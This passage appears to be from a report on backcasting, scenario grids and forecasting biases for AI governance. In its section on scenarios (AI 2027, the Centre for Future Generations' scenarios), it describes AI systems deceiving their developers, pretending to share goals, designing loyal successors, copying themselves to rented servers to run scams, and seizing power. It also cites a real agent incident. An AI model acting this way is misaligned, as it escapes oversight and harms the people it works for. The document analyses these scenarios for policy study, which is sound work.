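| 2028 | The course opens, and the ten hospitals agree on shared tests | Hospitals are reluctant to share patient records |
| 2027 | The ministry takes the first actions | No official is responsible for the plan |

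In 2027, then, the ministry should put one official in charge and get money for the course into the budget. It should also list every hospital's AI contracts with their end dates, and add a right to switch suppliers to any contract renewed that year. One hospital could rehearse a day without its main AI system, keeping the software on standby, and record what stops working. This would cost little and show how much the hospital already depends on the system.

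The trial in ten hospitals is the most important milestone because it could show that the plan is a mistake. If the replaceable model misses more tumours than the commercial one, the ministry has to decide how much safety to give up for independence. It might keep the commercial model for scans and apply the new terms only to letters and records. The ministry should say before the trial what result would make it change the plan.

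### Sixteen experts in Hungary

In the summer of 2022, Köves, Feher and colleagues in Hungary tried backcasting for AI as a whole, rather than for one use in one public service, as in the hospital plan. In *Entangled AI* (2024), they report finding no earlier backcasting study of the desired future of AI in general in the top-ranked journals. Their 16 participants included AI developers at energy and car companies, university researchers, a lawyer and a journalist.

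The group met for two one-day workshops. On the first day, participants moved between discussion groups and wrote headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into a single text, which the participants then revised. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and proposed steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. They spent about six hours on the vision and four on the steps. Afterwards, the researchers mapped how the ideas affected one another.

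In the participants' vision, AI is part of people's surroundings, rather like nature, and its use of energy and materials stays within what the planet can support. Anyone can study how it works. Experts and communities guide its development, and people may refuse to use it. Communities govern themselves partly through liquid democracy, in which people vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to someone they trust. Profit matters less, and society rewards useful work that is now unpaid.

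The researchers named this "entangled AI", a term the participants never used. They borrowed it from quantum physics to express how closely the vision ties AI to people, society and nature. On their map, individual well-being is the central variable, and ten others feed directly into it.

The study shows what these experts value much more clearly than how anyone could achieve it. A decline in the profit motive, for example, would be an enormous change, and Köves and colleagues do not explain who would bring it about or how. For policy, they mainly recommend mixing ideas from different disciplines, using backcasting more, and regularly consulting experts about their visions. The steps for 2025 would be especially interesting now because anyone could check whether they happened, but the article covers the vision in much more detail than the steps.

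All but one of the participants were men, and all were white and European. Köves and colleagues say this reflects who develops AI in Hungary. The group also included nobody who might have to live with AI without working on it professionally. Time was short, and nobody mentioned European Union regulation, although the EU was already negotiating its AI Act.

Köves and colleagues credit backcasting with helping the group avoid pessimistic results, but they had asked for an ideal future, so they were likely to get an optimistic one anyway. They also had no comparison group that discussed the same subject using another method, so it is impossible to tell how many of the ideas came from backcasting and how many the experts already held. The study reports no decision that anyone made differently because of it.

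### A day in Washington

Two years later, researchers from RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, added historical case studies to the method. They worried that AI might change society so much that people would struggle to imagine the result. History could help by showing how different the past was and by keeping the discussion realistic.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven-hour workshop, held at RAND's Washington office on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers divided them into two groups and gave each a scenario of 2045 in which AI had helped people flourish.

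In the scenario *Rising Choir*, an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them decide everything from where to put drinking fountains to what goes into treaties. Humanoid robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks. In *The Singularis*, people with and without AI implants live in harmony, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

Each group pretended to have written a bestseller in 2045 that explained how this future had come about. A journalist interviewed their representatives as if they were the authors. Over lunch, historians presented three case studies, on machines that displaced workers, on the booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then went back to their stories.

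In the morning, the group with *Rising Choir* spent much of its time disputing the scenario. The other group found a plausible start for its path, in which doctors use AI implants to treat chronic illness and patients later ask for implants that do more than restore their health. In the afternoon, both discussions broadened to institutions, regulation and investment. By the end, participants were worried about monopolies and about how few AI experts work for governments. They also wanted more international cooperation, and rules that protect the public without stifling innovation. These conclusions are reasonable, but many people have reached them without working back from a scenario set in 2045.

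The group was right to question *Rising Choir*. In the scenario, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045, which would take growth of about 16 per cent a year for twenty years, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. There are also two robots per person, or about 19 billion robots at the United Nations' projected population. Factories would have to build nearly a billion a year from 2025, about ten times the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. Robots that build robots might make this possible, but then a large part of the path is how those factories came to exist.

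Lempert and colleagues think the case studies helped broaden the discussion. They may be right, but by the afternoon the participants had also practised for a morning and made their most obvious objections. Separating these explanations would require comparing groups that heard the case studies with groups that did not. Lempert and colleagues did not formally evaluate this workshop, but they recommend such a comparison for future ones, along with surveys before and after.

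Most of the participants had prior ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute. Lempert and colleagues suggest inviting ordinary citizens, civil society groups and people from underrepresented regions next time, and letting participants create their own scenarios. The participants in Washington had to explain how the world reached a future they had not chosen and, in many respects, did not believe in, so the workshop was a poor test of what a committed group could do with backcasting.

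### Agreement about the vision, disagreement about the steps

People disagree about what they want from AI, and backcasting can hide the disagreement for a while. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about open AI, which roughly means AI whose weights, code or data outsiders can use. Seventy-five people registered, most based in the United States and more than half from universities. Participants worked in groups of seven to nine to describe the world they wanted in ten years and what part AI should play in it.

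The groups broadly agreed on shared prosperity, social justice, democratic control, personal agency and care for the environment. Several also wanted smaller models in place of endless scaling. Their proposed actions diverged. One proposal would shield developers of open models from legal penalties, while another would make developers liable for foreseeable harm. One group wrote that openness is compulsory, but also that some systems should stay closed to protect marginalised communities.

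The early agreement is not very surprising, since hardly anyone opposes shared prosperity and the organisers had invited many of the participants because of their work on openness, equity or human rights. A group that included the heads of large AI companies might have disagreed much sooner.

Smith and colleagues did not want to force a consensus and consider the contradictions a useful result. This is a fair defence of the method, since it is better to find a conflict between two policies in a workshop than after parliament has passed both. But participants still have to choose between the policies, and backcasting gives them no way to do so.

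Lempert and colleagues offer another reply. People will disagree about the ideal future, but some near-term policies are compatible with many of the futures they want. In the hospital example, the patients' group wants public control, the finance ministry wants low costs, and software companies want a market that new firms can enter.

| Possible first step | Public control | Low costs | Open market |
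|---|---|---|---|
| Give hospitals the right to switch suppliers and take their data with them | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Publish shared tests of hospital AI | Helps | Probably helps | Helps |
| Build a state-owned model that every hospital must use | Helps | Uncertain | Harms |

All three groups can support the first two steps even if they disagree about what 2040 should look like. The state-owned model is more divisive, but its opponents can wait to debate it until the trials have shown whether the country needs one.

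The Washington workshop weakly supports this reply. The groups started from different futures and ended up with overlapping concerns, including monopoly. One group had raised monopoly in the morning, but both heard a case study about it over lunch, so the overlap may owe as much to the case study as to the futures.

Some disagreements also come up immediately. If one side wants a company to publish the weights of a powerful model and the other thinks this would help terrorists, no first step satisfies both, and publishing cannot be undone.

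### When the path is hard to follow

Backcasting can produce a path that nobody is able to take. In a 2025 exercise by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, 21 experts backcast European AI policy from two futures set in 2045. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between what participants thought necessary and what they thought politically possible. In the future with faster progress, AI automates many jobs. Tax breaks for companies that retrain workers seemed fairly easy to introduce, while representing workers across many professions seemed harder. Sharing the gains from AI widely and shortening working hours seemed hardest, although these were among the policies that would matter most if AI replaced many workers.

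That group also struggled to make sense of its future. It is unclear why anyone would keep investing in production if AI makes it almost free. One participant asked, half-jokingly, whether everyone would become "rich or bored". Others could not agree on whether a national government, the EU or a global body should pay a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), or whether people would trust governments to run it.

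Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can respond to one another's views. European policymakers, researchers and campaigners considered the desirable policies for governing AI less probable and less feasible. Experts can be wrong about what is feasible, especially when a crisis changes what voters will accept. Some of the CEPS participants thought governments could redistribute income quickly if they had to, as the United States did under the New Deal in the 1930s.

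Planners can check part of the path with calculations. In one of the Japanese projects that Kishita and colleagues describe, researchers used simulations to look for technically feasible ways to cut Japan's carbon dioxide emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. The hospital plan's formula for inspectors is a much simpler check of this kind.

A backcasting team can be fairly confident when such checks rule out a plan on the stated assumptions, but it should be much less confident that a plan will work because it passes them. If the country trains 50 inspectors a year and a tenth leave, it cannot have 400 by 2040. Training 80 a year removes that obstacle, but the plan may still fail because of an election, a lawsuit or something nobody thought of.

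### Rivals with plans of their own

Backcasting is easiest when everyone shares the goal. Lempert and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study of how to end road deaths in the United States. Its participants were already committed to that goal. Car makers may object to the cost of a safety rule, but nobody is trying to increase deaths. In AI, companies and governments often have incompatible goals, and some expect to gain by moving first.

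The hospital plan is vulnerable to a determined supplier. In 2031, during the trials, a company might offer every hospital an excellent AI system free with its patient-record software. Hospitals would save money straight away, but by 2035 they could find it very hard to switch suppliers. While writing the plan, a ministry can prepare for this by asking somebody to play the supplier and look for the cheapest way to wreck it.

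Acting together also helps. A large supplier can ignore one hospital that demands the right to switch, but probably not 200. Agreements between rival countries are harder. The last stage of Amodei's plan for slowing AI, for example, depends on a deal with authoritarian states that may prefer to catch up.

Planners can also accept that they don't control the main events. Aires Gomes and colleagues told their participants to treat two futures as given, without asking whether they were likely or desirable. In one, companies lead AI research under global rules, and progress is fast. In the other, governments lead it in a divided world, progress is slower, and AI mostly assists workers. Participants then looked for policies that would help the EU within each future. The researchers concluded that public purchasing, giving workers a say, and learning from evidence would matter in both.

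This makes the policies less dependent on rivals' cooperation, but it also gives up much of what makes backcasting distinctive. The participants were no longer trying to bring about a future they wanted, and they found it hard to plan within constraints they might have preferred to change. The exercise is closer to preparing for exploratory scenarios. A planner could combine the two approaches by keeping the desired goal and checking whether each step still makes sense if rivals act unhelpfully.

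### Long plans in a fast-moving field

Kishita and colleagues call a horizon of 10 to 20 years "short-term". That suits power stations and railways, but AI can change a great deal in much less time. The Hungarian experts wrote their vision for 2060 a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The slower of the two CEPS futures already looks doubtful because participants had to assume that AI progress would level off, and there has been no sign of that in the year since the report.

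The CEPS participants also wondered whether elected governments could act fast enough if AI displaced workers quickly. The hospital plan raises the same concern, because its law takes effect in 2035. By then, the country's hospitals may have replaced their AI systems many times and reorganised their work around them.

Some things connected with AI change more slowly. Chip factories and power lines take years to build, so a long horizon is more reasonable for them than for a chatbot. A long horizon also suits training professionals and passing laws. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a two-day workshop in early 2025 at which experts from industry, universities and government imagined an ideal semiconductor industry and proposed measures to reach it.

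A planner can make a long-term plan more durable by setting goals that don't depend on a particular technology, where possible. The target of 400 inspectors assumes that people will do the inspections. By 2036, AI agents may do most of the testing, and a hospital may need only one person who understands the results and has the authority to switch the system off. A better milestone would be that every hospital can complete a reliable inspection within a week, whether people or AI agents do the work.

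The ministry should also repeat the exercise, as Köves and colleagues recommend that policymakers do with experts' visions. It could do this every year, redoing the steps but keeping the goal unless it had a good reason to change it. The early actions in the hospital plan would stay in the plan through most revisions. A hospital that can change suppliers in 2028 is better off even if the ministry abandons the rest of the plan in 2029. A course that trains 80 inspectors a year, however, is worth paying for only if hospitals still need them.

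## Scenarios that map several paths from the present

The CEPS participants had to plan within two futures that somebody else had written. Anyone who writes exploratory scenarios has to choose which few of the many possible futures to describe. One common method is morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s and applied to jet engine design. Planners choose the factors they are most unsure about, list the states each factor could take, and combine the states in every possible way. They then discard the combinations that make no sense and turn the rest into a handful of scenarios.

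### A grid of 27 futures

Suppose the health ministry wants to know what hospital AI might look like in 2035, and chooses three factors with three states each.

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| What AI can do | Stays at today's level; improves steadily; does most desk work in a hospital unaided |
| Number of suppliers | One; a few; many |
| When a doctor must approve AI's decisions | Always; only for treatment; never |

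This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. If two states clash, the planners can discard every combination that contains both.

If AI stays at today's level, the ministry is unlikely to let it act without a doctor's approval. This pair of states can occur with one, a few or many suppliers, so ruling it out removes three combinations and leaves 24. A single supplier would also struggle to keep the market to itself if AI stayed at today's level, because rivals would catch up. Ruling out that pair removes only two more combinations, because one of its three is already gone, and leaves 22. With many suppliers, the regulator might be unable to test every product well enough to do without doctors' approval. Ruling out this pair removes another two and leaves 20, which the planners can group into four or five stories.

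Checking pairs of states saves much more work in a larger grid. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

The planners have reason to keep the three combinations in which hospitals have very capable AI but doctors still approve everything. Competition could push the doctors aside, but regulation can prevent this, as it has for airline pilots. Deleting the three would leave 17 combinations, none with doctors in full control of very capable AI, so the ministry would be assuming an answer to one of the main questions it wanted to explore.

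### How three projects chose their paths

The most systematic application of this method to AI is *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those that mainly cause the others or follow from them. Each factor is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to binding limits. Nine factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, while all 25 would have given more than 33 million.

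The Centre for Future Generations describes four rules for discarding combinations. One of them excludes an American–Chinese arms race without automated AI research, because governments would not see AI as urgent enough. Applied as written, the four rules leave 210 combinations. The researchers used their own judgement to group these into about ten stories, which they then revised with the help of 20 outside experts. The final stories therefore depended more on judgement than on the grid, which is probably unavoidable when the result has to be short enough to read.

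Two of the rules are also confusing. One depends on whether the United States has a narrow lead over China. The list of factors defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but the rule defines it as at least a year. The other rule is meant to exclude futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, but the combination it lists is one in which safeguards fail. The researchers accept that harmless open models are plausible, and left them out of the scenarios because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but it makes the scenarios a poor guide to whether open models would do more good than harm.

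The final version has five scenarios, each with two endings. The researchers describe each scenario by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several lead it.

| Scenario | What happens | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Larger models bring little improvement | Useful, modest AI, or a wave of cybercrime using open models |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | A lively economy of AI agents, or companies that can pressure governments |
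| Diplomacy | An incident persuades governments to cooperate | Licensed AI under a treaty, or a pause that starts to break down |
| Arms race | The United States and China build secret state-backed projects | War over Taiwan, or an uneasy truce between blocs |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | Abundance with little human control, or AI that seizes power |

The scenarios branch into their different endings between early 2027 and early 2030, often for reasons other than policy. In Plateau, the ending depends on whether one last huge training run works. In Take-off, it depends on whether the AI systems share people's goals or have only pretended to. A policymaker can prepare for both outcomes but cannot choose between them at that point.

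Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They worked forwards from the present, repeatedly asking what would probably happen next, rather than using a grid. In their scenario, a leading American company's AI automates programming and then AI research. In October 2027 the company finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

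If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. If it slows down, researchers confirm that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and replace it with models whose reasoning people can read. The researchers then build superhuman AI that obeys its makers, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The writers finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome as well. They did not present it as a recommendation.

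Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, took a third approach in its AI Pathways project of August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for 2035 about futures that people often mention but rarely describe in detail. They drew on interviews and written feedback, with 13 named contributors to each. In one scenario, society gets many of the benefits people expect from AGI through Tool AI, which leaves decisions to people. The other describes d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. This approach speeds up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and vaccines, and spreads control over them widely. The two futures have no common branch point, and a society could pursue parts of both.

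AI Pathways is close to backcasting, since it starts from futures that many of its contributors would like. *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast. Its writers aimed for accuracy, and when they published it, they thought very advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, although their median estimates were later. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided not to, so readers can't tell how likely it thought Take-off was compared with Plateau.

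The projects also influenced one another. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, advised the Centre for Future Generations, which used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit. Both projects describe AI that speeds up its own development, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### How the scenarios compare with 2026

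Plateau has been the least accurate scenario so far. In it, progress levels off by late 2026 because companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest, and general-purpose agents still get lost in long tasks. In reality, agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system, and Alpöge used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Plateau probably also overestimates computing power. Its largest public models use well over 10²⁷ operations by the middle of the year, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than a tenth of that. Progress could still plateau later, but from a much higher level.

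In Big AI, a few American companies lead, as they have in reality, but Chinese companies fall more than a year behind by early 2027. The best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind. These models are also evidence against part of Arms race, in which Chinese companies stop publishing their weights in late 2026. Arms race also includes a secret American project that only about 200 people know about, and nobody outside government can check whether such a project exists.

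Diplomacy predicted the order of events surprisingly well, but its dates were wrong. Its turning point comes in late 2027, when an AI agent called Nova, told to make money quickly, copies itself to rented servers and collects about 140,000 dollars, mostly through scams. The real counterpart was the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In the scenario, the most safety-conscious American company calls for a ban on models above a certain level of capability in February 2029. Amodei called for slower development, though not for a ban, two months after the real attack. The United States now also has a hotline with China for AI incidents, as it does in the scenario.

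But the real political response has been much weaker than in Diplomacy. Within months of the scenario's Nova incident, governments hold a summit in Washington, agree to pool money for safety research, and begin planning an international inspection agency. After the real incident, the companies signed only a voluntary accord. The Centre's researchers seem to have expected a warning to come later than it did, and governments to do more about it.

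The Take-off scenario comes closest on the technology. By the middle of 2026, its AI agents have doubled the pace of algorithmic research, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the overall speed-up to 1.5 times. The factor to watch is whether AI can make the whole research process three times as fast. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. If those tasks were typical of all the company's research and the agents finished them instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the same work would go 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. To reach three times, AI would have to take over two thirds of the work. This is only a rough guide, because agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted, but the threshold no longer looks remote.

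Neither ending of *AI 2027* can be checked yet, because the vote that decides between them is still ten months away. Its writers became more cautious about dates after publication. Before November, even the one who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 then sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

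If they are right, the original story had roughly the right pace. We can't infer from the forecast which ending is more likely, because that depends on whether the AI deceives its makers and whether anyone decides to slow down. The story's politics have already diverged from real events. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of the danger from a memo leaked in October 2027, but a real chief executive published his own warning in 2026, more than a year before the fictional leak.

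AI Pathways is harder to check because it describes the conditions for a future without predicting that they will occur. The shift to agents has made its Tool AI scenario harder to reach since August 2025. Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, to make such claims easier to test by turning milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions. It also offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030.

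The prize rewarded good reasoning, which judges can assess immediately, while accuracy can't be assessed until the results are known. Even then, the results will provide little evidence about 2035, since a country might pass every early milestone on the way to Tool AI and still switch to autonomous agents in 2032. The questions would be more useful for choosing policies if they came in pairs. For example, one could cover the chance that most hospitals require a doctor's approval in 2030 if parliament makes suppliers liable for mistakes, and the other the chance if it does not.

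### Choosing a path while others compete

The slowdown in *AI 2027* is possible because the American company is ahead. Suppose a leader has a six-month advantage over a rival that never slows down. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader works at half speed, the rival catches up in twelve months, during which the leader makes six months of progress. In both cases the leader gains six extra months for safety work. A leader acting alone can therefore gain only as much time as its lead, so it would need a lead of a year or two to gain the time Amodei wanted.

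If a rival mostly copies the leader's published methods, it will also slow down when there is less to copy, so the lead lasts longer. Theft shortens the lead, as in *AI 2027*, where China steals the weights of an earlier American model before the committee has to decide whether to slow down. A slowdown is therefore more credible if the leader has good security, which it can improve without anyone else's agreement.

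Diplomacy relies on an agreement instead. In 2029 the American and Chinese presidents refuse to stop research in their own countries because neither trusts the other to stop. They agree to restrict only the public release of more capable models, which each side can easily observe. This modest step is the most believable part of the scenario, but it leaves both countries free to develop such models in secret and makes it harder for outside scientists to study them.

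The outcome then depends largely on a scientific discovery. In the better ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model in October 2029 and to prevent it six months later. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that requires licences for advanced AI, inspections of the companies and a 25 per cent tax on them. In the worse ending, new models stop reasoning in readable language, safety research fails to keep up, and in 2031 both countries begin to loosen the pause for fear of falling behind. The scenario gives good reason to fund safety research before negotiations start, but less reason to think that negotiators could maintain the pause if that research failed.

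Not all the changes needed for Tool AI require a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* lists legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. Liability can change what competing companies find profitable. Suppose the insurance company that could remove a supervisor from its claims process spends five dollars on each check, and the supervisor catches one mistake in every thousand claims that would cost a customer 10,000 dollars. The check then prevents ten dollars of harm per claim on average. If the insurer has to pay only 30 per cent of that harm, it saves money by removing the supervisor, but if liability covers all of it, keeping the supervisor is cheaper for every insurer in the country.

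Liability works less well for AI companies that use agents to build the next generation of models. Such research may have no customers who could sue, and the worst harm might cost far more than the company could pay. A country would need to limit this use directly, which brings back the problem of foreign rivals.

It is also unclear how much support permanent limits on agents have. Almost every expert interviewed for the project preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. But a reader responding to Foresight Institute's announcement reported that a ban on AI agents had received only one of 39 votes in an informal survey on the same forum. Foresight replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave AGI available for later. Temporary limits are easier to accept, but a company that expects them to end has a reason to keep developing agents in secret.

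The d/acc path needs less agreement, because a city can improve its own defences whatever its rivals do. The scenario includes small solar and battery networks that can keep running when the main grid fails. They pay for themselves by trading electricity, so a town might build them even if it had never heard of d/acc. The same reader pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity, and that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient. Those parts of the plan would need lasting subsidies, and a town under financial pressure would probably cut them.

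Spreading powerful technology widely also helps attackers. In one ending of Plateau, a company releases an open-weight model with safeguards that seem impossible to remove. A research group removes them by December 2027, and criminals use the altered model to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Supporters of d/acc could answer that better defences should come first, but making developers wait for them would require the sort of central control that d/acc tries to avoid.

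### When people push back

In most of these stories, public opinion follows events. A new model impresses people, then an accident frightens them, and governments respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this misses much of what drives history, and that scenario writers should treat AI futures as branching social and technical pathways. The paper mainly criticizes two accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. Jedlička objects that both accounts include plenty of feedback that speeds up this loss, but none that slows it. In both, workers hardly strike, voters hardly revolt, and different countries follow much the same course.

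The alternative is to look for recurring ways people change the path of a technology. People act on their interpretation of AI even if it is wrong, just as a false rumour can cause a bank run. Groups that lose their jobs may organise against AI, while those whose income depends on it may defend it. Existing laws and institutions may also lead the United States, China and the European Union in different directions. Jedlička thinks *AI 2027* may be more realistic than the gradual accounts in this respect because it includes rivalry between countries, though shifting alliances could still make events depart from its plot.

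Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before such AI exists. Predicting superhuman AI could then prevent it. Something like this may have begun in 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown partly in response to expected progress. It has not gone very far, because OpenAI's next model was in public use within weeks and the companies' accord has no penalties.

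The Centre for Future Generations considered public backlash as a factor, defining it as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It left backlash off the final list because backlash acts mainly through its effects on investment and treaties. But the threshold is so high that it would miss most backlashes that matter. A strike by nurses or a few local votes against data centres could change where and how companies use AI, even if most citizens did not want to shut down AI progress.

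Jedlička's mechanisms can explain almost any outcome, but they can't be used to predict which one will occur. People may defend AI if they become attached to AI companions, or resist it if they feel controlled by them, and the theory gives no way to tell which reaction will prevail. Jedlička acknowledges that the framework is not yet a systematic procedure for building scenarios. Adding factors also makes the grid grow quickly. If the health ministry adds the reactions of patients and hospital staff, with three states each, its 27 combinations become 243.

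The ministry could keep this manageable by asking which reactions would change a decision. Patients' mild dislike of AI letters probably wouldn't, but if doctors refused to sign off AI diagnoses, the programme would stop in every version that requires their approval. The planners could write that refusal into the relevant stories and ask doctors now what would make them refuse.

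## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

A story in which doctors refuse to sign off AI diagnoses could alert a ministry to a risk it had overlooked. It could also make the refusal seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have found both effects in experiments, but seldom in the kind of workshop that planners hold.

### Why a longer story can seem more likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

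Those estimates can't both be right, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The analysts made the same mistake about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which they judged more likely when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices.

In the analysts' defence, those who read about Poland may have learned of a possible cause of a suspension that the others hadn't considered. Finding neglected causes is a benefit of scenarios. But someone who learns of a new cause should also raise their estimate for a suspension from any cause, which must be at least as high as their estimate for the longer story.

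This error can be large in long scenarios. If each of a story's ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For the whole story to be 90 per cent likely, each step would need a chance of about 99 per cent. The ending may still be more likely than the whole story, because a different series of events could lead to it.

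Geoffrey Hinton's best-known failed forecast involved far fewer steps. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years because they would read scans better than people. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI made reading scans faster and cheaper, but hospitals responded by doing more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. The technical part of the forecast held up fairly well, but Hinton was wrong about how the technology would affect jobs.

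Rewording a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave a higher one. Only 25 per cent made this error when asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and only 11 per cent did when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

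### Probabilities that add up to more than one

People tend to give a possibility a higher total probability when it is split into more specific versions, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a large unpacking effect that Philip Tetlock found among political experts. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked them whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. When he split the outcomes into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

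Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09 rather than 1. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes who specialised in the subject did worst, and the exercise made experts raise their estimates for events that never happened. Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities partly protected them.

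Scaling probabilities to total 100 per cent does not correct the inflation caused by imagining more scenarios. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80 per cent chance of staying together and a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. The expert then imagines four ways it could break up and gives each 15 per cent, which brings the total to 140 per cent. Scaling everything down to 100 leaves a 43 per cent chance of a break-up, more than double the original estimate, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. When Tetlock's experts adjusted their figures in this way, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

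Historians who imagine other pasts face the same problem. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports experiments in which many experts on world politics surprised themselves when they worked through particular what-if scenarios. But the more effort they spent on these alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. Someone who has written six detailed histories in which AI stayed small and specialised will probably overestimate how easily that could have happened. The six tests for counterfactuals don't prevent this, because they apply to one story at a time.

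### Knowing how it turned out

People also make the opposite error of treating what happened as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Readers who had been told the British won gave it 57 per cent. In a further experiment, people could not undo the effect even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know the result.

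Collins notes that many of Tetlock's expert forecasters later claimed to have given the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they really had, though foxes did so less. Forecasters who don't remember being wrong have little reason to change their methods.

Counterfactuals can help reduce hindsight bias. In 1977 Fischhoff and Paul Slovic found that the bias shrank when people had to explain how a scientific experiment could have produced the opposite result. Most of OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, but everyone who now writes about 2022 knows that it did. Imagining a launch that hardly anyone noticed is a useful corrective, but imagining several more alternatives could undo the benefit.

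### Trials of scenario planning

Experiments on scenario planning itself are rare. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three, all with students. It also cites a study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but successful companies may be more likely to pay for scenario planning.

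In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) tested whether scenarios make people less confident. Business students chose strategic issues they knew about and gave a best guess and a range for quantities such as a company's profit margin. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People overestimate the likelihood of a detailed story, which leads overconfident managers to take an unwelcome future seriously.

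This defence depends on the two biases being about the same size. They may not be, and in Tetlock's Canadian exercise the correction went much too far. The students' wider ranges were an improvement only if their original ranges had been too narrow. They probably were, since people are often overconfident, but the experiment had no control group. A 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had one and found the opposite. Psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of, for example, the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades.

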